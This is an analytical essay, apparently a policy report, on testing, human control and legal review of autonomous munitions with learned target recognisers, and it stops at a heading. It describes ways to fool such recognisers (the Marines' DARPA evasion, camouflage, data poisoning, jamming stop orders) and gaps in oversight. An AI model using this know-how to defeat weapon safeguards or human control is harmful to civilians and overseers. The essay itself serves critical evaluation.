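The best-known example of what an opposing team can do comes from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, describes how engineers spent six days training a robot's detection software on a group of US Marines walking around. On the seventh day they put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up disguised as a fir tree. Eight people on one day is a very small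 sample, and software with broader training might have detected some of them. But the Marines knew nothing about machine learning and still beat the software by doing things the engineers had not thought to film.

Live-trial statistics are less reliable against an enemy who looks for weaknesses to exploit. Suppose the munition misses a tank in one trial in a hundred, always because of the same arrangement of camouflage net and branches. Its measured recall is 99%. An enemy who discovers the arrangement will put it on every tank, and recall will fall close to zero even though the munition hasn't changed. Random trials estimate how often a weakness comes up by chance, so they can't predict recall against an enemy who triggers it deliberately.

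The Department of Defense requires tests of several kinds of attack on the software. In evasion, an attacker deceives the weapon with something such as a painted pattern or a decoy. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data, for example by adding images of one type of tank labeled "truck". The required tests also cover interrogation and extraction, in which an attacker queries a system or retrieves information from it.

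An opposing team that is too weak can make a munition seem harder to deceive than it is. The team may have a fortnight, a rulebook and no captured munitions, while a real enemy has months and some wreckage to study. Even a strong team can try only the tricks known at the time, so its failure to deceive the munition doesn't rule out later tricks that might work. A good test report would therefore include how long the team had and how much it knew about the recogniser.

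### Many weapons at once

Forty munitions launched together can behave in ways that tests of a single munition do not reveal. The simplest cause is that they all carry the same recogniser, so their errors may not be independent. Even if one munition has only a 1% chance of accepting a certain tractor as a target, munitions that approach from the same direction in the same light may all make the same mistake, and forty of them might converge on one farm.

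The first strike also covers some vehicles in smoke and heats others with fire, so the thirtieth munition searches a landscape that looks quite different from the one in the trials. If the munitions share information, a false detection by one could draw the rest to the same spot. The Department of Defense calls unprogrammed patterns of this kind emergent behaviour and requires testers to describe any they find.

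Interactions between munitions are difficult to find because each extra munition multiplies the possible situations, and few ranges can fly forty at a time. Simulation can substitute for flight tests only if it represents smoke, heat and radio interference well enough for the interactions to appear. The Department of Defense warns that integration testing is necessary but not sufficient to detect all emergent behaviour. A cautious approval would limit the number of munitions launched together to the number that flew together in trials.

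### What has changed since 2023

The Air Force set up its test centre in 1951, partly to reduce aircraft mishaps. In *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies committee examined the centre's readiness for AI and wanted it to test AI-enabled systems as rigorously as it had tested traditional ones. The committee said this would require changes to the test community's processes, requirements and culture, because developers build AI-enabled systems differently.

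The Department has since issued all three of the test documents described above, and the rule that testers must withhold an independent set of data is a real improvement. GAO reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon planned to revise its weapon-testing policies by the end of the year, so these documents may soon change.

DOT&E, the office that checks whether programmes follow the rules, has become weaker. In fiscal 2024 it received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of a fast-track route for buying weapons. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026), an article on a GAO audit, reports that by February 2026 the office's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on that route. The article links workforce cuts to weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls". In August, according to Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon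 scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, the Pentagon stopped publishing its weapons-testing reports and said further cuts to DOT&E would save money, while critics predicted costly mistakes.

If the munition were not on DOT&E's oversight list, the army would still have to follow the manual, but DOT&E would not routinely review and approve the army's test plans. An army test team could then decide by itself that ten tractors were enough.

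DOT&E also wants to reduce or eliminate the separation between company, developmental and operational testing, so that evaluators can use data from every stage. This would save money and could reveal faults earlier. It is compatible with the manual as long as somebody still keeps the independent images away from the developers, which will be harder to ensure when everyone works on the same team to the same deadline.

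### Whether learned weapons are inherently unpredictable

Critics of autonomous weapons often describe machine learning as inherently unpredictable. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook uses similar language, listing the "inherent unpredictability of model outputs in practice" among the reasons traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

A learned weapon can be unpredictable without behaving randomly. A recogniser that has stopped learning will normally give the same score to the same image every time. But no two images in the field are quite the same, and nobody can reliably forecast the score for a new one without running the recogniser. The recogniser may also give wrong answers in a condition that lies between two where it was right, so successful tests on either side give limited assurance about that condition.

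Defenders reply that an army needs to know how often the weapon will go wrong in the conditions where soldiers will use it, not predict every score, and that it can narrow those conditions. If the rules for the munition fix the season, weather and terrain, only 64 of the 4,096 combinations remain, and testers could examine each fairly closely. Narrow limits also reduce the number of civilian objects the munition has to classify, and so its chances of making a mistake.

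This reply is strong, but it depends on soldiers staying within the limits and knowing when they have left them. Snow can start falling after launch, and scouts can overlook a farm. The GBU-12 shows that troops find new uses for weapons that work, and a unit under attack in November will want to use search mode regardless of what the summer trials covered. Software can enforce some limits, but it can enforce a search area much more easily than "open country with few civilian vehicles".

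Enemy adaptation is a bigger problem for predictability than weather or terrain, because limiting a weapon to certain seasons and terrain does not stop an opponent from trying new nets and decoys there. The weapon can stay predictable in varying weather for years, but a clever enemy may be able to make it unpredictable after capturing the first munition intact.

A learned weapon could therefore be predictable enough for some uses, and critics go too far if they mean that none can be. Tests could give a well-supported error rate for a munition that searches a small area of open ground for five minutes, soon after scouts have checked the area. The critics have the better case about an hour's search across farmland in a long war, because neither the testers nor the commander can say which conditions the munition will meet. Even in the small area, the commander will not know in advance which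 vehicle the munition will choose, which is the broad kind of unpredictability that the ICRC described.

Testers can partly resolve the disagreement for any given weapon by fixing the narrow conditions, giving a hostile team several months and full access to the recogniser, and counting the new types of failure it finds each month. If the team is still finding new types at the end, either the conditions are too wide or the recogniser is not good enough. If new types have become rare, the army has a reasonable basis for relying on the recogniser's error rate in those conditions, at least until an enemy does something the team did not try.

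## How tests establish that people can control the weapon

Even a recogniser with a low error rate will sometimes mistake a tractor for a target, and someone then has to prevent or stop the attack. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) write in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that testers have paid less attention to people's ability to do this than to the hardware and software. Testers can only measure control indirectly, by checking whether the weapon keeps to the limits people set, what its operator can see, whether an order to stop arrives in time, and what the weapon does when the link fails.

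### Limits on area, time and targets

A time limit restricts how many objects the munition examines. Suppose it searches at 30 metres a second with a camera that covers a strip 200 metres wide, and never covers the same ground twice. It examines 1.8 square kilometres in five minutes and 21.6 in an hour. If the area has two tractors per square kilometre and no tanks, and the munition classifies 0.5% of tractors as targets, the chance that it attacks a tractor is about 2% in five minutes and 19% in an hour.

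Testers can check that the munition obeys such limits by parking a tank just outside the search area, feeding the munition false position signals and recording what it attacks. These tests don't show whether the limits are the right ones. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) proposes that reviewers ask whether a commander can understand where and when the weapon might use force. It adds that a weapon with a broad target profile (the sensor pattern it treats as a target) may need a smaller area and a shorter time. "Armoured vehicles" is a broad profile, so by this reasoning the munition in search mode needs tighter limits than a weapon that homes in on one type of radar.

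### What the operator can see

The Department of Defense requires displays that trained operators can readily understand, that make clear which actions the operator performs and which the weapon performs, and that give feedback on the weapon's status. A tester could freeze a trial without warning, ask the operator which mode the weapon is in, what it is about to attack and what will happen if the operator does nothing, and use the share of correct answers as a score.

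Asking operators whether they felt in control is much less useful than testing how they perform. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a driving experiment in which people who reported more control tended to react more slowly when the automation failed silently. Between the study's two control modes, though, reactions were faster in the mode where people reported more control. These results suggest that feeling in control is a poor guide to how people will perform, but they don't show that the feeling makes people slower.

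### Ten seconds to stop an attack

Suppose the munition is in search mode with a working radio. It recognises a vehicle 500 metres away and approaches at 50 metres a second, which leaves 10 seconds before impact. The alert takes 2 seconds to appear, the link takes 1 second to carry the image to the operator and the order back, and the operator needs 5 seconds to decide. The munition then has 2 seconds to turn away or disarm itself.

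Now suppose the radio's specification allows a delay of up to 4 seconds, and jamming causes the full delay. The total is 11 seconds, so the order to stop arrives a second after impact. This happens even though the alert, the radio and the operator all perform as specified, because no specification limits the total delay.

Five seconds is also only a typical decision time. The next table is based on an assumed log-normal distribution with a median of five seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.4, so half of all decisions take longer than five seconds and some take much longer. The table leaves out the time the munition needs to turn away.

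| Link delay | Time left to decide | Decisions made in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 7 seconds | 80% |
| 2 seconds | 6 seconds | 68% |
| 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 50% |
| 4 seconds | 4 seconds | 29% |

Even with the fast link, one decision in five comes too late, and some of the timely ones will be wrong. If an operator is watching two munitions and both send alerts at once, the second alert has to wait 5 seconds for attention, and the order to stop that munition comes 3 seconds after impact.

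Testers can find such failures only by timing the whole chain. IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, argued in 2021 that evaluators need objective, mission-relevant measures of the team as well as separate measures of the person and the machine. Testers could send the munition towards tractors at unannounced moments, with tired operators and a jammed radio, and count how many attacks the operators stop. They would need 59 independent cases without a failure to show with 95% confidence that operators stop at least 95% of wrong attacks.

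Engineers can also give the operator more time. Recognising the vehicle at 750 metres would add 5 seconds, and a munition that circled until the operator answered would remove the deadline until its battery ran low. Confirmation mode has a safer default than supervised search mode, in which the munition attacks if the operator doesn't answer. In confirmation mode, a late answer means the army misses a tank.

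### When the link fails

Testers should cut the radio link before the munition finds a vehicle, and then while it is diving. They should also cut it in one direction only, a case that is easy to overlook. If images still reach the operator but orders don't reach the munition, the operator may press "stop", see that the order has gone out and believe the attack is over. The display therefore needs to show whether the munition received the order. Delayed approvals are also dangerous in confirmation mode, because one that arrives 20 seconds late might send the munition at a tractor that has taken the tank's place.

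In search mode, the munition is designed to attack without a radio link, so a test without the link would only confirm that it does. An operator cannot supervise the weapon without that link, even if the stop button works well on a test range free of radio interference.

### "Human judgment" and "human control"

Testers would measure different things under the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" than under "meaningful human control", which many other states prefer. Neither phrase has an agreed test. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) broadly defines meaningful human control as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene, with enough time to understand the information and decide. Article 36 defines it more loosely, in terms of the technology's predictability, the commander's information, accountability and the chance to intervene, and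 accepts that strength in one area might allow more latitude in another.

| | Appropriate human judgment | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|
| When people must decide | Possibly only before launch | Before launch, and usually during the attack |
| What to measure in people | How often trained commanders choose a suitable area, time and mode | The same, and how often operators notice and stop a wrong attack |
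| What to measure in the weapon | Whether it keeps to the limits and breaks off when it cannot | The same, and whether it reports back and obeys new orders in time |
| Search mode under jamming | Could pass | Would probably fail |

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a single weighted score for a state's control over a cyber weapon. It covers how well the state can understand, predict and override the weapon, how much time it has to intervene, and how well it can audit the weapon afterwards. An override that depends on a channel that might be unavailable scores 0.5 out of 1. Time scores 0 if an action becomes irreversible as soon as anyone can see it, and 1 if people have hours to intervene. The munition would score about 0.5 for override and very little for time. Adding the scores up is a mistake, because a high audit score could then offset a stop order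 that arrives after the explosion. The study also found no published basis for its exact weights.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. The software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board (2005), judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their assigned areas. But coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights in the same skies, or more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The board found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and designed for heavy missile attacks, and that the army had trained operators to trust the software.

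The battery's crew still made the decision to fire. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), they saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, got no reply when they checked electronically whether it was friendly, and fired within their rules of engagement. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without the aircrew knowing. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers had a poor picture of the airspace. The software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world and not just those Iraq might have had.

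The British inquiry estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, and thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if they had waited. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, gives less than ten seconds for the same engagement. The two figures may measure different intervals. If the British figure is right, the crew had time to think but very little information that would have made them doubt the symbol.

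Hawley reports that a series of earlier operational tests had shown the Patriot's software misclassifying aircraft, and the Defense Science Board found that the electronic identification system had performed badly in many training exercises. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported much the same. But the tests did not establish whether crews could make up for these faults. The developers assumed they could, and Hawley says nobody verified it. Officials tended to dismiss poor human performance as a training problem to fix later, and then mostly didn't fix it. Evaluators relied heavily on questionnaires, which are weak evidence because operators new to a system often "don't know what they don't know".

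The board recommended more operator control, and the Army tested new software and a new command arrangement in 2006. According to Hawley, friendly-fire engagements, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in that test. He also thought the soldiers had received too little training for the test to measure the new design fairly.

### How often people catch the machine's mistakes

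Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance warrants. In the best-known military-themed experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,016 adults in nine countries in 2022, asking them to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft. They then usually got advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. With AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% among people who knew least about AI, peaked at 25% among those who knew a little more, and fell to 16% among those who knew most. These are not error rates, because a switch could correct a mistake as well as introduce one.

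*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much heavier reliance on AI advice. In the first experiment, 135 people in a simulated drone mission had to remember whether a briefly shown image had carried an enemy or a civilian symbol. A humanoid robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed 58.3% of their identifications, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, barely better than guessing. The task did not copy real targeting, and participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right.

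Future officers did better in a newer study. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. Those figures include trials in which the advice was right; when it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the comparison group.

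The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure is doubtful. The number of trials it is based on matches the total for easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer already agreed with the AI. Excessive distrust is still a danger. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew rejected correct output from the ship's combat system in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner.

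The cadets volunteered, sat at a computer and faced no danger, so their results may overstate how well a tired crew would perform in combat. The study also didn't test the error most relevant to supervision, which is failing to act when the machine raises no alarm. Cadets switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of the time versus 4.6%). That is sensible if the tests were good. But if the army tells operators that a munition passed its trials and not that it performs poorly in snow, they will trust it too much in snow.

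Much of the difference between the cadets' results and those of the drone experiment probably comes from the images. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could check the advice against visible features, while in the drone task they had only their memory. An operator with a blurred infrared picture and 5 seconds to decide may be closer to the drone task, so trials should use pictures of that quality.

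### Supervision at machine speed

Critics say that a supervisor has no real control over a weapon that attacks faster than a person can judge. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) warns that time pressure may make human oversight more formal than meaningful. The ten-second example supports this criticism. With a 4-second link, a government could truthfully say that an operator watches every attack and has a stop button, even though most of the operator's orders would arrive too late.

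Defenders of these weapons reply that people can exercise control earlier, by choosing the area, the time, the targets and the conditions for breaking off, much as a gunner aims a shell but does not steer it after firing. People also cannot directly control large groups of machines. *GURU* (2026), which deals with teams of uncrewed aircraft, cites a Pentagon research programme that considered up to 250 robots at once. It proposes that people stop piloting continuously and instead set goals and constraints, handle exceptions and give authorisation. This is a good answer for a ship under missile attack over empty sea, because the targets are distinctive, few civilians are near, and the ship could be lost while waiting for a person to decide.

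But the Patriot crews were working within classification criteria, rules of engagement and flight routes that officials had chosen in advance. These limits were better suited to airspace with many enemy missiles than to airspace with many friendly aircraft. Setting limits in advance gives people control only if they can foresee the conditions well enough to choose the right limits.

Testers can also examine whether the limits commanders set on a munition in advance give them real control. They could give commanders the information they would have in war, let them set the limits, and then run the mission with unexpected changes, such as a farmer moving machinery or snow starting to fall. Afterwards the commanders would say which attacks they would have forbidden. If there were very few, the limits gave them real control, even without a stop button. An operator with 4 seconds to decide could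 not make up for limits that allowed many such attacks.

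## Reviewing a weapon that is retrained or learns after approval

Trials measure one version of the munition's recogniser. Suppose that six months into a war the enemy starts hanging branches and strips of cloth from its tanks, and the recogniser fails to identify most of the tanks. The maker might be able to retrain it in days. The retrained weapon would have the same airframe, warhead and name as the approved one but different internal numbers in its recogniser, and somebody would have to decide how much of the old evidence still applied.

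### Updates, new uses and field learning

In the simplest case, the developer retrains the recogniser and sends the same file to every unit. Engineers can freeze that version and test it before soldiers load it.

The army may also put the weapon to a new use. Adding lorries to the target list requires retraining, but the army can move the munition from summer farmland to a desert without changing the software. The old test results remain accurate for farmland, but they don't show how the weapon performs in a desert. Anyone who checks only for new software will miss the move.

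In field learning, the weapon adjusts its own recogniser during operations. A munition that destroys itself has at most an hour to learn, unless it radios what it learns to others, while a reusable drone could keep learning for months. Drones that began as identical copies would become different from one another, until none matched the version the testers examined. Nobody would label what the drones saw, so one that destroyed a tractor and recorded the strike as a success would become more likely to attack another tractor.

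### How a small fix can spread

A simplified recogniser with four features shows why retraining can change the results for objects it was not meant to affect. The recogniser adds 4 points for a gun barrel, 2 for tracks and 1 for a warm engine, subtracts 1 for a ragged outline, and reports a target at 4 points or more. A tank under the new camouflage has no visible barrel and scores 2. The developers retrain on pictures of such tanks, and the training program adds 0.7 to the value of each feature in the pictures.

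| Object | Visible features | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank in the open | Barrel, tracks, warm engine | 7 | 8.4 |
| Tank under the new camouflage | Tracks, warm engine, ragged outline | 2 | 4.1 |
| Tracked tractor | Tracks, warm engine | 3 | 4.4 |
| Lorry | Warm engine | 1 | 1.7 |

The recogniser now finds the camouflaged tank, but it also reports an ordinary tractor in a bare field in July.

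In the toy, an object's score rises by 0.7 for every feature it shares with the camouflaged tank. Real recognisers behave similarly, with millions of internal numbers in place of four. If a small training step of size η raises the score of image a, the score of another image b changes by about

η × g(a) · g(b)

where g lists how strongly each internal number affects an image's score, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Two images that look quite different to a person can depend on many of the same numbers. Developers limit the damage by mixing tractors and other old examples into the retraining, which holds their scores down, but they can do this only for objects they think to include.

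### Regression tests

In a regression test, engineers rerun earlier tests on the new version and look for cases where it performs worse than the old one. A computer can rerun tests on stored images and simulated scenes overnight, but repeating live flights takes about as long as it did the first time.

Reviewers have to compare the old and new versions case by case. Suppose the old version wrongly accepted 10 of 2,000 tractors as targets and the new one also accepts 10, but only two of the tractors are the same. The error rate is still 0.5%, yet the new version would attack eight tractors that the old one ignored. If all eight are the same model, and that model is common near the front, the army has a new problem that can't be seen in the error rate.

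Regression tests can find faults only in stored cases. They also become less useful as developers learn which images failed, so testers need to withhold those details and add new images after each update.

An update can also weaken human control without making the recogniser less accurate, so testers who reran only the image tests would miss the problem. If the new version recognises a vehicle at 450 metres instead of 500, the operator of a munition approaching at 50 metres a second has one second less to decide. With the decision times assumed earlier and a one-second link delay, the share of decisions made in time would fall from 80% to 68%.

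### When US rules require another review

The Department of Defense requires a new senior review of an approved autonomous weapon when its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to take it outside the scope of its earlier approval. The modified weapon then needs both approvals again.

| Change to the munition | New senior review? |
|---|---|
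| A lighter battery | No |
| Retraining on more pictures of nets that the approval already covered | Probably not |
| Retraining for a new kind of camouflage | Arguable, since the algorithm and the expected countermeasures have both changed |
| Adding lorries to the targets | Yes, unless the approval covered them |
| Adapting search mode for snow, which the approval excluded | Yes |
| Adding search mode to a munition that had only confirmation mode | Yes, because the weapon becomes autonomous for the first time |

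The directive doesn't define "substantially". In practice, the armed services are the first to judge whether an update needs a review. The directive provides for written records of exemptions, but not of decisions that an update falls within an earlier approval. A programme could send out ten updates, judge each one minor, and leave senior officials with no record of how much the tenth differed from the version they approved.

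The wording also creates an incentive not to retrain. Read literally, the rule on expected countermeasures applies to modified versions of a weapon. Retraining the munition to cope with new camouflage might therefore trigger a senior review, while continuing to launch the old version, which now works badly, might not. The directive partly makes up for this by requiring the services to monitor changes in the environment and identify when more testing is needed, but that testing does not necessarily lead to a new decision by senior officials.

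The directive separately requires appropriate tests of any changes made after initial operational testing, to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded", with automated tools used whenever feasible. Additional tests are needed for new or revised operating states, which are variables that describe the system's status, such as "searching" or "disarmed". Changes in how the weapon moves between states may require new operational testing of the whole system. These rules suit conventional software, and they would require tests when search mode is added. But retraining can change which vehicles the munition attacks without changing any operating state. Whether the required tests would cover such a change depends largely on whether officials count the ability to ignore a tractor as a critical safety feature, which the directive doesn't settle.

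The directive puts DOT&E in charge of much of this follow-up testing. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, even though more frequent updates would give it more work.

In NSPM-11, the White House ordered agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The maker could not, for example, send a new recogniser straight to a brigade. But the order doesn't specify who in the government must approve the change or what test results they should see first.

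### Fast correction against thorough testing

Before fielding a weapon that needs senior review, the Department of Defense requires a demonstration that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Its testers must also confirm that the algorithms can be rapidly reprogrammed on new data. These demands are sensible because a weapon will repeat its mistakes until it is corrected. However, they conflict with the demand for rigorous tests after each change, and the department's directive sets no time limit for reprogramming or testing.

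The reported time to correct a fault depends on whether officials include testing. If retraining takes two days and testing takes six weeks, a programme could report a correction time of two days or about six weeks. The longer figure is more accurate, because until the tests are finished nobody knows whether the new version has corrected the fault or moved it elsewhere. A useful demonstration would therefore start with a fault the engineers had not seen before and end with a tested version loaded on a munition.

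Better preparation could speed up testing without removing any tests. The White House gave officials until October 3, 2026 to submit standard methods for testing and sustaining AI in national security systems, for review before any publication. It also asked for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. A range that kept tractors, nets and simulated villages ready could test an update much sooner than one that had to assemble them each time.

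### When a changed weapon is legally new

Article 36 covers "new" weapons, and lawyers disagree about how much an existing weapon must change to count as new. Buchan argues that only a material change, judged case by case, requires another review, and rejects continuous review across a weapon's life. Under this test, cyber software built to defend a state's own networks needs another review if it gains the ability to pursue attackers into their own networks, but a drone made smaller and lighter to save fuel does not.

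Other thresholds for a new review are lower. Britain's Ministry of Defence said in 2016 that "any change in a systems' use or capability" leads to further review, and the guide by Lawand and colleagues includes any weapon modified after it has passed review. The US requirement for legal reviews doesn't exempt minor modifications. Australia goes furthest, with a plan, quoted by Buchan, to extend reviews of autonomous weapons from inception to "in-service use". A version of Australia's internal guide from April 2024 is online.

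The case for Buchan's threshold is partly practical. Sweden's delegation was conducting two or three reviews a year in 2017, and reviewing every monthly update to a single weapon would require twelve. Lawyers who had to approve that many reviews might soon sign them without reading them.

Nobody can tell from the size or purpose of a retraining whether it is material. When a drone is made lighter, engineers can largely work out in advance what the change will affect, but the toy recogniser became dangerous to tractors through a change meant only for camouflaged tanks. Buchan's threshold can work for learned weapons only if engineers test every version and give the lawyers the results before anyone decides that a new review is unnecessary. That is closer to the Australian position than it first appears, and the main remaining difference is whether a lawyer looks at every set of results or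 only at those that engineers consider important.

Buchan argues that a state must also review a weapon again if the state's legal obligations change, even if the weapon itself has not changed. For example, if a country joined a treaty that required human approval for every attack, its lawyers would have to reconsider search mode.

### Learning between reviews

Field learning is harder to fit into Article 36 because reviews are supposed to come before use. Many lawyers favour periodic reviews after deployment, but if a drone learns something in March and lawyers examine the change in June, the drone may have spent three months attacking in ways nobody had reviewed.

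Later reviews can still be lawful if lawyers assess both what the weapon does now and everything it could reasonably learn to do before the next review. This is feasible only if engineers restrict the weapon's learning, and the restrictions need to be tighter where a mistake would carry more legal risk.

Suppose a reusable version of the drone learns to adjust its dive for wind. Engineers can limit the range of adjustments and test the extremes, so lawyers might reasonably approve months of such learning in advance. Learning what an armoured vehicle looks like is different, because any change could lead the drone to treat a protected vehicle as a target. Lawyers could approve that kind of learning only if they could rule out harmful changes before the next review, which they probably could not do with current recognisers. The drone would have to collect images for its developer to use in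 retraining, and the retrained version would be an ordinary update.

It is hard to let a single recogniser learn greater caution, such as how to recognise ambulances better, without also letting it loosen its limits, because the parameters that help it spot an ambulance also affect its scores for other vehicles. Engineers could instead put the learning in a separate program that can cancel an attack but never start one.

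Even well-designed reviews face practical obstacles. Forty drones that have had different experiences may need forty separate examinations, near the front, by people who understand the software. Automatic reports of what each drone has learned would help if they could get through jamming. An enemy could also use decoys to make the weapon learn the wrong behavior. Buchan warns separately that attackers may hack into a deployed system and reprogram it. Such tampering is harder to notice in a weapon that is expected to change.

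Draft legislation in the U.S. Senate (2026) would require operators to keep the ability to deactivate deployed systems that show unintended or illegal behaviour. For drones that learn, it would also be useful if operators could restore the last reviewed version, since an army that can only switch its drones off will be reluctant to do so during a battle.

### How quickly a war demands updates

Dated records of how often Russia and Ukraine retrain their recognisers are hard to find, although their war is the obvious place to look for evidence on speed. Just Security describes two cases from 2025. Russia deployed the V2U in February, and in June Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb struck airfields deep inside Russia with quadcopters that could adjust their flight and identify targets after losing contact with their pilots. Neither case includes the date of a software update, so neither supports an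 estimate, in days or weeks, of how often recognisers are retrained.

The US also hasn't published how long a senior review takes. Defence Secretary Hegseth's complaint about slow committees referred to the Pentagon in general. In an older case, three years passed between the Patriot losses and the Army's test of new software, though that was the time taken for a correction rather than a review.

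If the enemy changes its camouflage every E weeks and the army needs D weeks to field a response, soldiers have an up-to-date recogniser for (E − D)/E of the time, or never if D is at least as long as E. This assumes that the enemy never returns to an old design. The delays below are invented, for lack of real figures.

| Steps before fielding | Delay | Enemy changes every 6 weeks | Every 12 weeks | Every 26 weeks |
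|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting images, retraining and computer tests | 3 weeks | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| The same, plus live trials | 8 weeks | 0% | 33% | 69% |
| The same, plus two senior approvals | 20 weeks | 0% | 0% | 23% |

An army that put every update through the full review process would almost always be out of date against an opponent that adapts quickly, but fielding an update quickly helps only if the update is good.

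### The munition after the camouflage changes

Suppose the search area again contains two tanks and twenty tractors, with the same assumptions as before. In dry summer weather, the original recogniser accepted 90% of tanks and 0.5% of tractors. The new camouflage cuts the share of tanks accepted to 20%. A careless update restores that share to 90% but raises the share of tractors accepted to 5%.

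| Version and conditions | First attack hits a tractor | First attack hits a tank | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, old camouflage | 4% | 95% | 1% |
| Old version, new camouflage | 8% | 34% | 58% |
| Careless update, new camouflage | 29% | 71% | Under 1% |

Waiting to update the weapon is worse for civilians as well as for the army. The old version's chance of hitting a tractor doubles, and nearly one in five of the munitions that attack anything hits a tractor. The careless update is much worse for the farmers, but a commander who counted only destroyed tanks would consider it a success.

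A fault this large is easy to find. In a test on 100 different tractors, the careless update would make about five errors, while the old version would usually make one or none. Testers could run that comparison on stored images in a day. Smaller faults, and faults that appear only in unusual light or terrain, would take much longer to find. In the meantime, the army could use confirmation mode where the radio works and suspend search mode elsewhere.

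Suppose the maker then produces a careful update that finds 90% of the camouflaged tanks and accepts no more tractors as targets than before. Under Buchan's test, the update probably needs no new legal review, because the weapon's function and its risk to civilians are the same. Under the British wording, it does need one, because the weapon can now find tanks it used to miss. An Australian lawyer would look at the results in either case. In the United States, the answer would depend on whether the original approval covered "camouflage" or only the nets in use at the time.

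Approving some updates in advance could preserve most of the speed without giving up the review. When senior officials and lawyers first approve the munition, they could also set conditions for later updates. Each update would have to keep the same targets and areas, stay below a maximum rate of mistaking tractors and ambulances for targets, complete a minimum number of live flights, and be tested on images that an independent team keeps from the developers. An update that met these conditions could go to the troops without new signatures, with a record for the officials to inspect later. One that failed them, for example by adding lorries to the target list, would go back for a full review. The test team's independence would become more important, because for most updates nobody else would check the new version before soldiers launched it.

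## Checks by cleared overseers and by analysts using public evidence

Suppose the army's test team approves an update to the munition after flying it over ten tractors when it should have used 200. The public would not learn this from an announcement that the update had passed its tests. A cleared overseer, who works outside the programme but may read its secret files, might find out but could repeat only part of what was in them. Journalists and researchers without clearances can publish anything they find, but they have to work from wreckage, film, contracts and released papers.

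### Who can read the American test record

DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, has the most direct access to the evidence. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons, including the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam. Its director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress, as the Office of Senator Warren (2026) notes in a letter of August 12. Three other bodies can see classified evidence.

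| Overseer | What it might learn about the munition | What it can publish | Who can limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOT&E | Whether the trials were realistic, if the munition is on its oversight list | A yearly unclassified report | The defence secretary, who controls its staffing |
| Defence Department inspector general | Whether officials followed Directive 3000.09 and recorded exemptions | Unclassified reports and summaries | The defence secretary, who can halt an inquiry on security grounds |
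| GAO | Whether testing works across many programmes | Audits, once the department has checked them for secrets | The department, which can declare findings classified or controlled |
| Defence committees of Congress | Whatever the classified reports and briefings contain | Hearings, letters and speeches | Their own majorities, and the department's willingness to share |

The department does use its power over GAO's reports. In July 2026 it blocked one on the F-35 fighter, saying that it contained controlled unclassified information, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*

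Members of Congress have the most freedom to speak. They may see classified material because of their office, although their aides need clearances. The Constitution protects what members say in debate, so a senator could read the munition's error rate aloud in the chamber without risking prosecution. Members very rarely do this, since their colleagues can discipline them and the department might tell them less in future. For a few especially secret programmes, the department may brief only the leaders of the relevant committees.

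Being cleared to read a file also doesn't give an overseer the power to demand it. Terrill notes that Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, who wrote the August letter, are ranking members of armed services subcommittees. They lead the minority party there and cannot compel an answer by themselves. Senator Gallego's office likewise asked for replies to its questions about the directive by June 26 but could not enforce the deadline.

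### What the Pentagon has to tell Congress

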